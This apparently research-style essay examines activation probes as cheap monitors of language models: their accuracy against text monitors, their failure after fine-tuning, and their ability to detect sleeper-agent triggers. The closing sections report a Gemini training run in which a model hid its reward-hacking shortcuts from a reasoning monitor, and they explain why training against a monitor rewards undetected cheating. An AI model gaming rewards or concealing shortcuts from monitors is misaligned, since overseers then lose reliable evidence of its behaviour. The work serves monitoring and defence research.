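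To train a probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts the probe's weights and constant until *p* is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. A few hundred examples can be enough. The model's own weights stay fixed.

### What the probe shares with the model

The probe uses features the model has computed, but it has its own weights, constant and threshold, and its labels come from outside the model. The boundary between the two is therefore easy to draw, and the model cannot rewrite the probe as long as the software that runs them keeps them separate.

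A probe meets only half the requirement for evidential independence, because its standard comes from the labels but its evidence comes from the model. It is like a boiler checker that has its own temperature limit but relies on the controller's temperature estimate. When a model reviews its own patch, the same weights supply both the evidence and the standard.

### Cheap enough to check every request

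The main argument for sharing a substrate is cost. Using a second language model to read every conversation could double operating costs. A probe avoids most of this expense because it reads activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because people who defend computers ask similar questions. The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was prompted to classify the same requests, and they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. The error measure gave the most weight to false alarms.

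Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training them on long prompts increased the training cost more than tenfold. Part of the problem was that averaging across a long document gives a short passage little weight. One of the new designs instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Google now uses probes informed by this work in its public Gemini services. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

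They also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade, which has two thresholds:

- If *p* ≤ *τ*₁, accept the request.
- If *τ*₁ < *p* < *τ*₂, ask the language model.
- If *p* ≥ *τ*₂, flag the request.

One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8 percent of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

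A cascade sends a request to the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive, so the language model can't catch errors the probe makes with a high-confidence score. In the cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model also had the same weights as the monitored model, although it ran in a fresh conversation.

### Probes against monitors that read text

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four probes with two text monitors on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The text monitors were Qwen3Guard, a specialised safety model, and a general model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. They tested each monitor on complete responses and also while the model was still writing. The table shows both text monitors and the two best-performing probes.

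| Monitor | AUROC on complete responses | Harmful responses caught during writing | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

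Qwen3Guard was the most accurate, but it needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe. The probe also raised the fewest false alarms during writing. A developer without enough computing power to run Qwen3Guard on every response would lose fairly little by using the probe.

AUROC makes the probes look slightly better than they would be in practice, because it doesn't account for the choice of threshold. Guan and colleagues set thresholds on one set of complete responses so that 5 percent of the safe ones would trigger an alarm. On new responses, Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6 percent of the safe ones, while the probe that averaged over all tokens flagged 19 percent.

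The advantage of probes is that they take little enough compute to run continuously, not that they give earlier warning than text monitors. A probe can read the activations a prompt produces before the model starts its answer, as Google's probes do, but a text monitor can read the prompt then too. In this comparison, Qwen3Guard typically raised the alarm sooner. The positions in the table also don't show whether an alarm came before the harmful part of a response.

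The third argument is that activations may contain information that the output doesn't show. Neither the Gemini study nor this comparison tests it directly, because a careful reader can generally recognise a harmful request or response from the text. Tsatsos describes a better test, by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024. They used "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. They subtracted a model's average activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, and the resulting direction revealed when the trigger was present.

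This is evidence that a probe can detect an important change before any bad behaviour appears. However, a model deliberately trained to respond to a trigger may represent that trigger unusually clearly, and a harmful tendency that arose by accident might be harder to find.

### What the model must represent

A probe can detect only distinctions that are present in the model's activations. If a model wrongly treats a boiler sensor's readings as Celsius, and its activations would be the same if the readings really were in Celsius, no choice of probe weights can reveal the mistake.

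A probe that works may still be responding to something simpler than its developer intended. Tsatsos checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers that used only the text of each prompt, such as its words or short sequences of letters. One set of prompts, XSTest, makes the comparison fair by using the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. It includes harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

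The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from two other collections. But they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not, so they were evidently detecting partly the appearance of harm as well as harm itself. An earlier study that Tsatsos cites found that word counts could match probes at detecting malicious requests.

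The information can also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Suppose one activation records the command to the boiler's fuel valve and another records the valve's actual position, with +1 for open and −1 for closed. The valve is faulty when the two disagree. A linear probe would need a positive score for both kinds of disagreement:

*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0.

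Adding these shows that *b* must be positive. But the probe also needs a negative score for both kinds of agreement:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* < 0.

Adding these shows that *b* must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements, even though the product *x*₁*x*₂ is −1 exactly when the valve is faulty.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built probes that can add products of activations to a linear score. The probe starts with the linear score and stops if the resulting probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds terms for pairs of activations, then for larger groups, until the probability is close enough to either value or no terms remain. For certain categories of harmful prompt, some of these probes were up to 10 percent more accurate than linear ones. The additional terms let the probe make better use of the model's activations,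 but those activations are still its only evidence.

### What happens when the model changes

Developers often update a model after training probes on its activations. An update can change what those activations represent, even though the probes' weights stay the same.

The boiler's checker could fail in the same way if it read the water temperature from the controller's memory. Suppose an update switches the controller's stored temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The checker's limit is still 200, but boiling water now gives a reading of 100, so the checker doesn't respond. Isolating the checker prevents changes to its limit, but not to the units of the readings it compares with that limit.

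Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often updates cause this kind of failure. He trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks:

- detecting harmful requests
- detecting high-stakes situations
- detecting personal information
- distinguishing unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, from safe ones that resemble them

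Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven involved fine-tuning with adapters. Three kept a separate adapter switched on, three merged the same adapters into the model's weights, and one trained an adapter on a quantized model. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 usable cases.

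Quantization did little harm to the probes. The median AUROC loss was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type. Only 16 of 840 cases lost 0.05 or more, and no probe's AUROC fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable.

Fine-tuning did much more damage. The median loss was about 0.04 for ordinary adapters and 0.06 for the adapter trained on a quantized model. Between 43 and 54 percent of cases lost at least 0.05, and almost 14 percent fell below 0.70. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from what the adapter had learned rather than how the software applied it.

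The losses also depended on the probe's task. Across all the updates, 57 percent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8 percent of those that distinguished unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones. Fine-tuning a model for safety left the unsafe-request probes comparatively stable, so changing a behaviour does not necessarily disable the probe for it.

In most cases the information was still present in the updated model. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. He could also repair the old probes without labelling new examples, by realigning the updated model's activations, and this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. In the boiler, an engineer could similarly compare old and new readings at a few temperatures, work out the conversion and apply it before the checker makes its comparison.

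Repairing a probe takes little work, but the developer has to know that it needs repair. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning. He also found that information available before an update helped predict which probes would fail, so a developer with many probes could test the ones most likely to fail first.

### Why identical behaviour is not enough

A developer might hope to skip the test if the updated model still gives the same answers. A theorem in Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explains why this would be unsafe. It concerns the last layer of a model, whose activations *h* determine the scores for each possible next token. Suppose two models, perhaps with entirely different weights, produce the same scores for every input. If their last layers are the same size and, roughly, neither model has unused dimensions there, their activations are related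 by

*h*′ = *Mh* + *c*,

where *M* is an invertible matrix (a transformation that can be undone) and *c* is a fixed list of numbers. This is called an affine map. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a simple example, in which *M* is 1.8 and *c* is 32.

If a linear probe works on the first model, some linear probe must work equally well on the second. Its weights and constant are

*w*′ = (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* and *b*′ = *b* − *w*′·*c*,

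where the raised T means that the matrix's rows and columns change places. These values give every input the same score as before. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the old weights will work.

Suppose an update swaps the model's two activations in the boiler example, and later calculations change to compensate, so the model's answers stay the same. The request to bypass the switch now produces (1, 2), and the request to test it produces (2, 1). The old probe scores them −1 and 2, so it flags the harmless request and misses the harmful one. Swapping the probe's two weights repairs it completely.

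The theorem makes Duan's successful repairs less surprising but does not guarantee them. It covers only the last layer, while developers often put probes in middle layers. Fine-tuning is also supposed to change a model's answers. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly match, but how closely their activations match depends on the details of the last layer.

They also determine exactly what can carry over from one model to another. A probe can't detect a change in the activations that leaves its score the same. In the original boiler example, adding (1, 2) to the activations adds 2×1 − 2 = 0 to the score, so the probe gives (2, 1) and (3, 3) the same score. A single linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations detects changes along only one of 4,096 independent directions. More probes can cover more directions, but they still miss any change that doesn't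 alter at least one probe's score.

Lee and Kondor discard the directions invisible to the probes and call what remains the "probe-visible quotient". If two sets of probes on different models can compute the same scores for every input, their quotients match exactly, even if the rest of the activations have nothing in common. Lee and Kondor used this to transfer safety probes from a Qwen model to one from another company, Mistral, without labelled examples from the Mistral model. The method also identified cases that the transferred probes could not cover.

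### Probes that survived a larger change

Tsatsos found much less damage than Duan, even though the models had changed substantially. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two models derived from each base model. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

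To measure the change, Tsatsos found the direction in the activations that leads from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. In the successors, this direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on the other prompts.

A rotation reduces the distance the probe measures between the safe and unsafe groups. If a rotation by an angle *θ* were the only change, a fraction cos *θ* of that distance would remain. At 30 degrees this is 0.87, which is usually enough for the probe to tell the groups apart. The distilled models kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the distance, more than their rotations alone would have left. The swap in the boiler example is a rotation of 180 degrees, which has a cosine of −1, so the two groups change places.

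Duan's fragile probes for personal information don't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Judging from Duan's counts, about half of the probes for harmful requests, which most closely match Tsatsos's probes, lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning. Any of several differences in method could explain the gap. Tsatsos selected a layer that worked well for each base model and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, while Duan tested six fixed layers, including early ones, and used only the last token. The two studies also used different prompts and different kinds of training.

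Together, the studies show that neither the size of an update nor a measured rotation reliably indicates whether a probe still works. Tsatsos's results are encouraging for harmful-request probes in the model families he tested, but they don't justify skipping Duan's test, which needs only a modest set of labelled examples.

A developer can also avoid the problem by having the probe read a different model's activations. Guan and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had received safety training. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the success rate of their test attacks rose from 6 to 50 percent. They then passed the model's responses through the unchanged 32-billion-parameter model, ran the rolling probe on that model's activations, and blocked any response the probe flagged. The success rate fell to 4 percent, while unnecessary refusals rose only from 10.8 to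 12.4 percent.

The fine-tuning could not make this probe outdated, because the model it read had not changed. But the larger model had to process every response, so the probe lost most of its computational advantage. It also could no longer access anything the smaller model had represented but not written.

### Training against a monitor

Fine-tuning can move the features that a probe reads even when nobody is trying to change them. The effect may be more systematic if the monitor's verdict is part of what the model learns from. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise

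*R* = *T* − *λm*,

where *T* is its score on a task, *m* is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. Honest work earns a task score of 6. A shortcut that exploits a flaw in the scoring earns 9, but incurs a penalty of 5 if the monitor detects it. A detected shortcut is therefore worth 4, less than honest work. An undetected one is still worth 9, so training favours it over both.

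The penalty may still work if the model never happens to produce an undetected shortcut during training, because training can only reinforce what the model does. But the developer cannot tell from the formula whether the alarms stopped because the model stopped taking shortcuts, so a falling alarm rate is weak evidence of better behaviour.

This coupling can arise without a shared substrate. A monitor with different weights on a separate computer would have the same problem if its verdicts had helped train the system it monitors, because isolating the two while they run doesn't remove a dependence formed during training.

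Google has described an accidental case involving a model's written reasoning, the text that some models produce while working towards an answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had shown in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that a language model could detect shortcuts in coding tasks by reading another model's reasoning. This could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

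*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The 61 percent refers to how often words associated with such shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to about 46. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone could have concluded that the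 problem was shrinking when it was growing.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, because Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model.

The result concerns written reasoning, so its percentages do not apply to probes. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but it may not be able to lose an internal feature as easily if it needs that feature for the task. However, Duan's results show that ordinary fine-tuning often moves the features a probe reads without destroying the information in them. The incentive problem does apply to probes. If training rewards a model for a low probe score, a low score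 is no longer independent evidence that the model is behaving well.

Google uses probes and monitors of written reasoning to protect Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' alarms to find and fix weaknesses in its training tasks.

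Fixing a task gives the model a different incentive from penalising an alarm. If the developer in the example repairs the flaw in the scoring, the shortcut might score 2 instead of 9 whether or not the monitor detects it, so honest work would score higher either way. But the monitor can lead the developer only to the flaws it detects, and a shortcut that never sets off an alarm will keep its score of 9.
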